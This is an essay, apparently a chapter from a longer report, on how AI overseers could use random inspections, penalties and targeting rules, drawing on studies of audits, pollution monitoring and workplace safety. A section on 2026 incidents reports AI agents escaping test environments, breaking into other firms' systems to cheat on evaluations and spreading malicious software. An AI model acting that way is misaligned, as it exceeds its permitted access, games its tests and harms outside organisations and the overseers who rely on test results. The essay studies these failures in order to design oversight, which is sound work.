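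If the overseer always checked, the developer would comply, and the overseer would be tempted to save the cost of checking. If the overseer never checked, the developer would break the rule. Neither can settle on a fixed choice, so both end up choosing partly at random. The overseer checks just often enough that breaking the rule brings the developer no advantage, and the developer breaks it just often enough that checking is worth the cost:

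inspection rate = G / (d × F)

violation rate = k / (d × B)

Here k is the cost of a check and B is what catching a violation is worth to the overseer. With the earlier figures, the overseer checks 25 per cent of the time, which is 60 / (0.8 × 300). If a check costs €100,000 and catching a violation is worth €2 million, the developer breaks the rule about 6 per cent of the time. Doubling the fine doesn't change that rate, because the overseer responds by checking half as often.

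The overseer can do better by publicly committing to an inspection rate and choosing developers at random. If it announces that it will check 26 per cent of them, each faces an expected fine of €62.4 million for a violation that would gain it €60 million, so they all comply. The commitment is difficult to keep because legislators may wonder why they are paying for checks that find nothing, and reviewers who rarely see violations may get worse at spotting them. If their detection rate fell from 80 to 70 per cent, the overseer would have to check about 29 per cent of developers to maintain compliance.

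Developers should therefore know how often the overseer checks, but not when they will be checked. If the overseer checked everyone only in March, a developer that could change its behaviour quickly would comply only for that month each year.

### Watching past offenders more closely

Some overseers lack the resources to inspect at even the minimum rate. American environmental regulation seemed to show that they might secure compliance without it. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms still complied a significant part of the time.

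In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation. In his model, the regulator divides firms into two groups with different inspection rates and fines, and moves them between the groups based on their record (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*). A firm in the closely watched group then has two reasons to comply: to avoid a fine and to leave the group.

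Suppose an overseer can make only 12 checks a year among 100 developers like the one above, and each check is certain to find any violation. If the checks are spread evenly, each violator faces an expected fine of €36 million, so no developer complies.

Now suppose the regulator puts 60 developers on an ordinary list and 40 on a watched list. It checks 10 per cent of the ordinary list each year, gives violators only a warning, and moves them to the watched list. It checks 15 per cent of the watched list each year, fines violators €300 million, and moves developers back to the ordinary list if they pass.

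A watched developer that breaks the rule gains €60 million and expects a fine of €45 million, so it still comes out €15 million ahead. But complying gives it a chance of returning to the ordinary list, where the expected fine for breaking the rule is lower. If it values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's, that chance is worth about €25 million, so it does better by complying. All 40 watched developers therefore comply, whereas the same 12 checks previously secured no compliance. Each year six violators join the watched list and six developers leave it, so the lists stay the same size.

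However, the other 60 are still breaking the rule, and the reward for the 40 is being allowed, in practice, to break it too. That might be acceptable for late paperwork, but not for tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. For the most serious duties, the overseer needs enough checks to deter every developer at once.

The theory also has limited support. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results may not hold if firms differ or the regulator doesn't know their compliance costs. When Cason and Gangadharan tested the scheme in a laboratory, participants changed their behaviour less sharply than the model predicts. *Regulatory dealing* explains the puzzle differently, arguing that a regulator may tolerate violations in some places in exchange for better compliance in others.

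### What happened when inspectors came

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace-safety agency randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 others in the same industries and regions.

Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent at the inspected firms relative to the others. The researchers counted compensation claims rather than injuries in firms' logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit. The improvement lasted for at least five years, the longest period they studied. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs, wages or sales.

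The random selection makes this good evidence, but the study isn't quite a randomised experiment. The researchers didn't have the list of firms the agency drew from, so they had to find similar firms for comparison. The Department of Labor's review of the study, which has the same title, rates its causal evidence as moderate for this reason.

A more important limit is that the study measured the effect of inspections only on the firms inspected. Levine (2012) acknowledged in testimony to Congress that the method couldn't measure how the threat of inspection affected other workplaces. If the threat made uninspected firms safer too, the comparison would understate the total benefit of inspections. If it had no effect, an AI overseer that inspects 40 of 100 systems shouldn't expect the other 60 to improve.

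Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the threat of an audit in an experiment with 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to build a road with government money, typically about $8,800. A village normally had a 4 per cent chance of a government audit. After the money had been awarded but before construction began, officials in a randomly chosen group of villages learned that auditors would certainly come.

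Olken's own engineers then measured how much of the money had gone into each road. They dug holes to estimate the quantities of sand, rock and gravel, and asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. They also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost during honest construction.

In villages with the usual 4 per cent chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent where an audit was certain. Olken's overall estimate of the reduction is about eight percentage points. The estimate varied with the statistical method, and one version found a fall of only 4.8 points, which could have been due to chance.

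Most of the reduction seems to have come from the threat of an audit. It was about the same in villages that auditors visited both during and after construction as in those they visited only afterwards. Olken's engineers had also finished measuring before the final audits began, so corrections made during those audits couldn't have contributed to the measured reduction.

This is strong evidence that people respond to an audit before it happens. It is less encouraging about partial inspection, because more than a quarter of the money still went missing when the chance of an audit was 4 per cent. Olken didn't test any rate between 4 and 100 per cent, so the experiment can't show whether checking a quarter of the villages would have worked nearly as well as checking them all.

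### Cleaner air every sixth day

The best evidence of evasion comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. The EPA requires counties to keep fine particles below a national limit, but many of its monitoring sites take a reading only one day in six. A site cost about $21,000 a year on that schedule and $41,000 with daily readings, according to EPA figures from 1993. The agency publishes the sampling calendar in advance.

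Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to compare air pollution on the one day in six when monitors took a reading with pollution on the other five. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on days without a reading. The difference was more than 7 per cent after a month in which pollution had exceeded the annual limit, but there was no difference when a county was far below the limit.

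Several comparisons make a coincidence unlikely. The difference did not appear around sites that took daily readings, or around sites measuring pollutants with no legal limit. It also disappeared at 490 sites after they closed, although the calendar still showed when readings would have taken place.

Factories could hardly have arranged all this by themselves, and Zou found signs that local governments had helped. Many local governments issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy on days when pollution may become unhealthy. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue one on a day with a scheduled reading. These warnings may have protected people's health, but their timing suggests that officials were also trying to protect their counties from penalties.

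On average, though, the evasion was small. Most pollution comes from sources that nobody can easily turn down for a day, and counties well within the limit had no reason to try. Sites that took a reading every third day showed a difference of less than 0.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. Zou suggests that doubling the frequency of checks may remove much of the problem, but some evasion was still detectable around certain sites.

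### Evidence that lasts until the check

Predictable checks worked in Indonesia and partly failed in the United States. The Indonesian villages knew for certain that auditors were coming, but they could not take sand out of a road and put it back for the inspection. Air pollution disperses, so a clean reading one day proves little about the next. Surprise inspections matter most when people can improve their conduct for a check and then go back to what they were doing.

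AI developers leave some evidence that lasts and some that they can quickly change. Training data, pre-release test results and managers' signed approvals last if the law requires developers to keep them, so an overseer that can detect forgeries can announce in January that it will examine them in June. Developers can change a model's filters, the staffing of a monitoring team or the limits on an internal agent within hours, so checks on these need to be unannounced. The European rule that lets evaluators have logging of their activity switched off also helps, because it stops a developer from learning what they are testing and preparing the model for it.

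The EU's present system is rather predictable because the law gives the AI Office specific grounds for an evaluation and doesn't provide for random selection. A developer with good lawyers may reasonably expect that complete and careful answers will keep evaluators away. Random selection would remove that assurance and take a moderate amount of staff time. If the office had 30 developers to oversee and checked a quarter of them each year, it would need about eight evaluations. If each took four people three months, the evaluations would occupy eight staff full-time, a fifth of the safety unit.

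### Penalties that people fear

Even when an audit was certain, 19.2 per cent of the money went missing in Indonesia, largely because audits seldom led to a serious penalty. Auditors reported problems in 90 per cent of villages, but most were matters such as missing receipts, which could not prove theft. Prosecutions were rare, and the main danger for officials was embarrassment, since auditors read out their findings at a public meeting. Olken found that audits worked best in villages where the head faced an election within two years. An estimated 6 per cent of the money went missing in those villages.

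In AI oversight, the equivalent of a missing receipt might be an incomplete log, which is evidence that a developer kept poor records but not that it released a dangerous model. Finding incomplete logs will deter developers only if the law punishes poor record-keeping itself. Otherwise, a developer may be better off losing a log than keeping one that proves a violation.

Fines will also fail to deter when the gain from evasion is large enough. Suppose the developer with a turnover of €10 billion expects to gain €1 billion by releasing a model before a rival does. Even certain detection and a €300 million fine would leave it €700 million ahead. An order to withdraw the model is a stronger threat because it takes away the gain as well. If the developer would lose both the full €1 billion and the fine, a combined probability of 1,000 / 1,300, or 77 per cent, would be enough to deter it, though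 achieving that would still take a lot of checking. The overseer would also have to act quickly, because a developer that has been selling a model for a year has already collected much of the gain.

Large fines may not deter small developers. The EU's maximum fine is never below €15 million, so even a start-up with little revenue can receive a large one. But a start-up with only €2 million in the bank can't lose more than that, and its owners may close it. Fines are even less of a threat to a group that publishes a model anonymously.

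Company fines also fall mainly on shareholders, while the decision to skip a test may come from a manager who hopes for a bonus this year and expects to leave before anyone investigates. The Indonesian elections suggest that penalties work better when they reach the people who made the decision. Lawmakers could do something similar by requiring a named executive to sign the test results and making that person liable for false statements.

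### Moving the harm elsewhere

Indonesian officials also found benefits that the auditors didn't examine. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of village officials were 8 points more likely. On average, 30 per cent of the households surveyed had paid work on the road. Officials may have hired relatives because they were reliable, but Olken thinks the evidence points more towards favouritism. An overseer that measured only the missing money would have overestimated how well the audits worked.

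AI developers can evade partial inspection in several ways. If the overseer examines only released models, a developer can use its riskiest models internally. If stricter rules begin at a certain amount of training computation, a developer can stop just below that threshold. It can also move work to a subsidiary or country outside the overseer's remit. An overseer can reduce this evasion by reserving some of its random checks for places where it doesn't expect to find anything, including internal models and systems just below the threshold.

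Zou's results suggest that evasion doesn't always increase harm elsewhere. Counties reduced pollution when the monitors were running and then returned to normal. They don't seem to have shifted it to unmonitored days. Partial monitoring may therefore have led to slightly cleaner air than no monitoring, but its readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was. For an AI overseer, misleading results could be more dangerous than a gap in coverage, since people may trust a system because it passed.

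### Faults that nobody chose

Becker's condition applies only to decisions, because a developer cannot weigh the gain from a fault against the expected fine without knowing that the fault exists. The developers whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026 had not ordered the break-ins, and a larger fine would not have revealed which part of the test environment was going to fail.

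Penalties can still reduce accidents indirectly by making developers more careful. A developer that expects to pay for a break-in may hire another engineer to look for ways out of its test environment. This helps with dangers the engineer can imagine or find, but less with abilities nobody expects.

Heavy penalties can also make it harder for regulators to learn about accidents. If a developer pays a fine for every incident it reports, its staff have a reason to avoid looking closely or to describe an incident as trivial. American aviation regulators deal with this by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. AI overseers could do the same for accidents while continuing to punish companies that conceal them.

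Inspections help with unforeseen faults because an inspector may notice what a company has missed. Levine lists information from the inspector among the possible reasons Californian workplaces became safer. But this helps only the systems the overseer checks, or others with the same fault if the overseer publishes its findings.

The value of partial inspection thus depends heavily on how many faults are deliberate. Suppose 20 of the 100 systems would contain a serious fault without oversight. The overseer makes 40 thorough checks, which give a combined detection probability of 0.32, enough to deter the developer in the example.

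| Faults from skipped tests | Unforeseen faults | Faults deterred | Faults found | Faults remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 6.4 | 13.6 |

Checking 40 systems is as good as checking 100 if all the faults come from skipped tests, but the other 60 get no benefit if none do. Nobody knows what share of faults in advanced AI comes from skipped tests. The table is also based on the optimistic assumption that developers who run the required tests will find and repair the faults those tests are meant to detect.

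### Harm that no fine can undo

A fine imposed after a catastrophe compensates nobody if the company can't pay it. A developer worth €50 billion that causes €1 trillion of damage would bear at most a twentieth of the cost, so even a rational owner would take too little care. When harm is irreversible, the law has to punish dangerous conduct before it causes damage, for example by fining a company for skipping a test even if its model turns out to be safe.

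Deterrence can make a catastrophe less likely, but a few developers may misjudge or ignore the odds of being caught, and one may be enough to cause it. Compliance of 98 per cent would be a remarkable success for ordinary harms but might not prevent a catastrophe.

Different AI risks depend on different people's choices, and a penalty can reach only some of them.

| What goes wrong | Whether a penalty on the developer can help |
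|---|---|
| A developer skips a required test or falsifies its results | Yes, if it must keep records that an overseer can verify |
| A developer weakens a model's safeguards after a check | Yes, if later checks come as a surprise |
| A developer releases a model too early to beat a rival | Only if the penalty outweighs the advantage, perhaps by withdrawing the model |
| An agent escapes through a known weakness in a test environment | Largely, because the developer can pay to repair it |
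| A model has a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for | Hardly at all |
| A model behaves better in tests than in use, without anyone intending it | Only by encouraging the developer to look for it |
| A terrorist uses a model to make a weapon | Only through the developer's safeguards, since the terrorist may not fear punishment |

The most serious cases often involve several of these at once. The risk that a model helps someone cause a pandemic depends partly on whether its developer runs the required tests and protects the model from theft, and random checks with credible penalties can influence both. The risk also depends on whether the tests are good enough to reveal what the model can do. A developer afraid of penalties will run the tests conscientiously, but it may still release a dangerous model if the tests miss the dangerous ability.

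## Whether the dangerous cases can be picked out beforehand

The threat of a fine doesn't get developers to fix faults they don't know about, so an overseer that checks 40 of its 100 systems needs to choose the riskiest 40. The calculations so far apply to an overseer that either chooses at random or already knows which systems are riskier, but most regulators have only partial knowledge of this.

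Choosing well matters most when coverage is low. An overseer that checks a share c of its systems at random will reach, on average, a share c of the faulty ones. Perfect selection can't do better than reach them all, so:

largest possible gain from targeting = 1 / c

An overseer who can check 40 of 100 systems would find two and a half times as many faults by targeting perfectly as by choosing at random, but only a quarter more if it can check 80.

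### Factories in Gujarat

The environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat was inspecting many factories less often than its own rules required. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of plants, bringing them closer to the required minimum. Inspectors normally chose which plants to visit, but the regulator had to assign these extra visits at random.

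An earlier version of the paper reports that plants in this group were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking a pollution limit. But inspectors were no more likely to find extreme polluters, those emitting at least five times the limit, and the plants complied only slightly more.

The extra visits achieved little, probably because the inspectors already knew which plants polluted most. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of the plants normally got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. In their simulations, inspections of plants the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. At that ratio, adding 100 random inspections to 100 chosen ones doubles the work but increases the benefit by only a third.

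This is strong evidence against spreading inspections evenly. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information on pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so even rough knowledge was much better than choosing factories at random. An AI overseer may know less than that regulator did, because a dirty factory often stays dirty for years, whereas a developer may replace its main model every few months, and last year's findings may not apply to the new one.

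### Which workplaces to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee, so they have much more to gain from targeting. In a programme that began in 1999, OSHA surveyed tens of thousands of workplaces in dangerous industries each year and listed the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates. When a local office couldn't inspect all the listed workplaces in its area, software chose at random which ones it would visit.

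*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses this lottery to compare workplaces that OSHA picked for inspection between 2001 and 2010 with others on its lists. It estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent. It then uses machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent.

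OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most. Inspecting those with the most predicted injuries would have worked nearly as well. This is encouraging because it is usually easier for an overseer to estimate how dangerous something is than how its owner will respond to a visit. Johnson and colleagues found similar benefits when they based the predictions only on data that OSHA would have had at the time.

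OSHA's lists did worse because they relied on old injury rates. The 2008 list, for example, used rates from 2006. A workplace that had a bad year may since have repaired its machines, or may have been unlucky. In The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the same researchers estimate that better targeting could have prevented injuries to up to 16,000 workers over the decade.

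The size of that gain is uncertain. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by only 4 per cent in the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance. Chance could plausibly explain that result (p = 0.07). The 4 per cent figure probably understates the effect, because it makes no allowance for the 24 per cent of workplaces that lost the lottery but were inspected within three years.

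Targeting by reported injuries also rewards employers who report too few. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* warns that this targeting sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules, and away from some that hide injuries or have dangerous conditions that haven't hurt anyone yet. OSHA tried to limit underreporting by auditing a random sample of the reports. Each year it also added some workplaces to the inspection list because they had reported very few injuries or hadn't answered the injury survey.

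National authorities in the EU could eventually copy this method for hiring tools or credit scoring, where there may be thousands of similar systems and many complaints to learn from. It won't work for the most advanced models, because there are too few developers and too few serious incidents to train software to predict disasters from a system's features.

### A bank that outgrew its category

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Its main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve, applies stricter rules to larger banks, and SVB had been subject to lighter rules until its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own work and found that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew.

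Total assets were a poor guide to either of the bank's main weaknesses. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble. The bank had also put much of this money into long-term bonds with an average duration of 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut the bonds' value by about 6 per cent.

A size threshold also takes effect late when a bank grows quickly. The Federal Reserve's main threshold of $100 billion applies to a bank's average assets over four quarters. A bank whose assets triple steadily over two years already has about $121 billion when that average reaches $100 billion. Transition periods gave SVB still more time before the stricter rules applied.

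Supervisors were slow to adjust as well. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's inspector general, found that the team for regional banks hadn't changed its approach as SVB became larger and more complex, and that the handover to the team for large banks was ineffective. Examiners didn't lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, seven months before it failed.

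Poor selection was only part of the problem at SVB. Supervisors had identified many of the bank's weaknesses but failed to make it fix them, and 31 warnings were still open when it collapsed. The Federal Reserve accepted that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have saved it. An overseer can therefore choose the right company and still fail. SVB is still a good reason to watch how fast a company is growing and to prepare for closer supervision before it crosses a threshold.

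### Counting operations

The EU AI Act also selects advanced models by size, presuming that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it should be exempt.

A common estimate for ordinary language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

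Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words the model learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the threshold. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text takes 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

This rule is attractive because a developer can work out before training starts whether it covers a model, and a regulator can apply it without testing anything. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that very large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators can track who is doing them. The rule also spares small companies.

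But a fixed threshold will catch more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 (a 90 per cent interval), and that 45 to 148 will have passed 10^26. If a full evaluation takes four people three months, as assumed earlier, the 36 people whom Stan counted in the AI Office's evaluation unit would need between 2.9 and 8.5 years to evaluate every model above the EU's 10^25 threshold once.

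Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. A rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the record would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, which would occupy less than half of the unit. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer when a rival trains a bigger one, so a moving threshold keeps the workload steady partly by dropping models that may be just as dangerous as before.

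Training computation is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. Caputo wrote in January 2025 that developers seemed to be gaining less from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from text. They were instead improving models by having them reason for longer before answering. The Act counts all computation used in training, which may include stages after pretraining, but this measure is hard to extend to the computation a model uses each time it answers a question. Two models on the same side of the threshold can therefore differ greatly in ability.

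More efficient training also weakens the rule. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take only about 1.2 × 10^23 in 2028. The threshold could then miss some models that would have caused widespread alarm in 2024, while catching many unremarkable ones.

The threshold can still serve as a first filter. Caputo expects it to matter more in practice than a legal presumption normally would, because the Act's other tests are vague and the AI Office has too few staff to examine every model that might qualify. The Commission can add models to the list or remove them, but it must first notice which ones are misclassified.

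### Choosing developers instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose selecting companies for regulation instead of models. The strictest duties would fall on a few large developers, which the law might identify by their annual spending on AI research and development. These duties would cover each company's conduct as a whole, including how it protects its models from theft and uses them internally.

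Overseeing developers rather than individual models suits an overseer with few staff. If there were ten developers to oversee, the AI Office could assign three of the 36 people in its evaluation unit to each, and those people could stay with the company as it replaced one model with another. A developer couldn't avoid oversight by training a model just below a threshold, and a university that trained one unusually large model wouldn't need a compliance department.

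The drawback is that a small company can produce a dangerous model, perhaps by retraining one that a larger developer has published. Caputo expects many more companies to reach the frontier if huge pretraining runs stop being necessary, which would make spending a less reliable guide too. A large developer might also split its research among subsidiaries, although lawmakers could prevent that by treating the whole group as one company.

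An overseer can combine the two approaches. Illinois already does, since its audit duty depends on both computing power and revenue. But a law that requires both conditions leaves out any small developer, however powerful its model. Covering a developer that meets either condition would close this gap but make the list longer.

### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents in the summer of 2026 offer a limited test of these selection rules. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' capabilities in a closed environment. As Stan reported, two of them, including the flagship, Sol, used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the test. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It thought these agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked,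 not to steal the answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems.

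Either selection rule would have covered the right developers. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly train models well above 10^25 operations, and both would be on any list of the biggest spenders. That was an easy test, though, because anyone asked which companies had the most capable agents would have named these two. The evidence is also biased towards companies that noticed a break-in and disclosed it. If a smaller developer's agent had got out unnoticed in the same months, the selection rules would look better than they are.

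### The right developer at the wrong moment

The break-ins happened during testing, so a check at release could have come too late, or never if the model stayed inside the company. The AI Office had no enforcement powers until 2 August, and even with them it would have needed a reason to look at the test environments in the spring.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examine how four laws and proposals treat AI systems that a developer uses only internally. They point out that these systems often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's code and computers. Companies may use "helpful-only" versions that try to comply with any request. Customers and journalists can't report problems with a system they never see, so the overseer depends on what the developer chooses to disclose. The table gives the paper's findings as of January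 2026.

| Law or proposal | Does it cover internal use? | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Apparently, but systems used solely for scientific research are exempt | A general safety framework and serious incidents; a detailed report only when a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but with key terms undefined | Summaries every quarter; incidents within 15 days |
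| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, but with key terms undefined | Summaries every quarter; incidents within 72 hours |
| Proposed US federal evaluation law | No enforcement before release | Code, data and weights on request, if it knows whom to ask |

Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed. Quarterly summaries are better, but a change made at a random point in the quarter will wait an average of a month and a half before the quarter ends. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. A summary at the end of September would have helped people learn what happened, but it would have come too late to stop the attack.

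Kwon and Casper also note that internal systems may change continuously, without the clear versions customers expect. Under the EU's code, a developer of a model with systemic risk must reassess it after a material change, but the developer decides what counts as material. An overseer could instead require developers to report specific events, such as when they first use a more capable model internally, give a model internet access or remove a safeguard. This would still depend on honest reporting, but developers would have less room to decide that nothing important had changed.

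This would create more work, because a developer may change an agent's permissions every day. The overseer could require notice only for its most capable models and examine a few of the notices in detail. It could also make unannounced visits at random times. If a weakness in a test environment lasts three months, the chance that at least one of four visits in a year falls within that period is:

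1 − (3/4)^4 ≈ 0.68

If each visit has only a 50 per cent chance of finding the weakness, the figure falls to 41 per cent, which is still far better than waiting for a release. The same four visits would have only about a 3 per cent chance of coinciding with a three-day attack, so inspectors should look for lasting weaknesses, such as poor isolation or missing alarms. If two people spend a week on each visit, four visits to each of ten developers would take 80 weeks of staff time a year, or about two full-time jobs.

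OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work after the break-ins, when the weaknesses had already caused damage. Random visits in April or May might have found some of the weaknesses earlier, but only if the visitors understood the test environments at least as well as the people who had built them. An outside team would find it hard to learn that much in a week.

### What targeting overlooks

Random checks deter developers who might otherwise expect no inspection, and they also let an overseer find out whether it is choosing the right systems to check. An overseer that checks only the systems it considers dangerous learns nothing about the rest. Suppose it is responsible for 100 systems, checks the 30 it considers riskiest, and finds serious faults in 12. If 2 per cent of the other 70 are faulty, it has found about 90 per cent of all the faulty systems, but if 20 per cent are, it has found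 only 46 per cent. The overseer could not tell from its own records which was the case.

The overseer may then make its selection worse by learning from those records. If it tests mainly for hacking abilities, most of the faults it finds will involve hacking, and it may conclude that it should test for hacking even more. A few checks chosen regardless of expected risk can break this cycle.

Both studies of targeting depended on random inspections. In Gujarat, these did little to reduce pollution, but they let the researchers measure how much better the regulator's own choices were. OSHA's lottery gave Johnson and colleagues comparable workplaces with and without an inspection. If officials had picked every workplace themselves, it would have been much harder to separate the effect of an inspection from their reasons for choosing the workplace.

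If a chosen check achieves three times as much as a random one, as in Gujarat, an overseer that makes four of its 40 checks at random loses only about 7 per cent of its immediate results. It also has to avoid replacing a dull system in the random sample with a more interesting one, since that would bring its own judgement back into the choice.

An overseer learns slowly from so few checks. If ten random checks among the 70 supposedly safe systems find nothing, up to about a quarter of those systems could still be faulty, at 95 per cent confidence. After 30 clean checks over three years, the limit falls to about a tenth, provided the systems haven't changed much and the checks find every fault. The overseer therefore needs to run the programme for several years, with similar methods and good records, before it can say much about the systems it has been leaving out.

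There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an overseer can give each of them some attention and has little reason to choose among them by lottery. It can instead randomise the date of a visit, the internal model it examines and the kind of risk it tests for. A small share of visits could go to companies that no selection rule covers, which would give some idea of whether dangerous work is going on there.

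Random checks are a poor way to find a single potentially catastrophic system. If one of 100 systems has an ability that could kill millions, ten random checks have only a 10 per cent chance of including it. The overseer would do better to define the high-risk group broadly and check every system in it for that ability, even if most checks find nothing.
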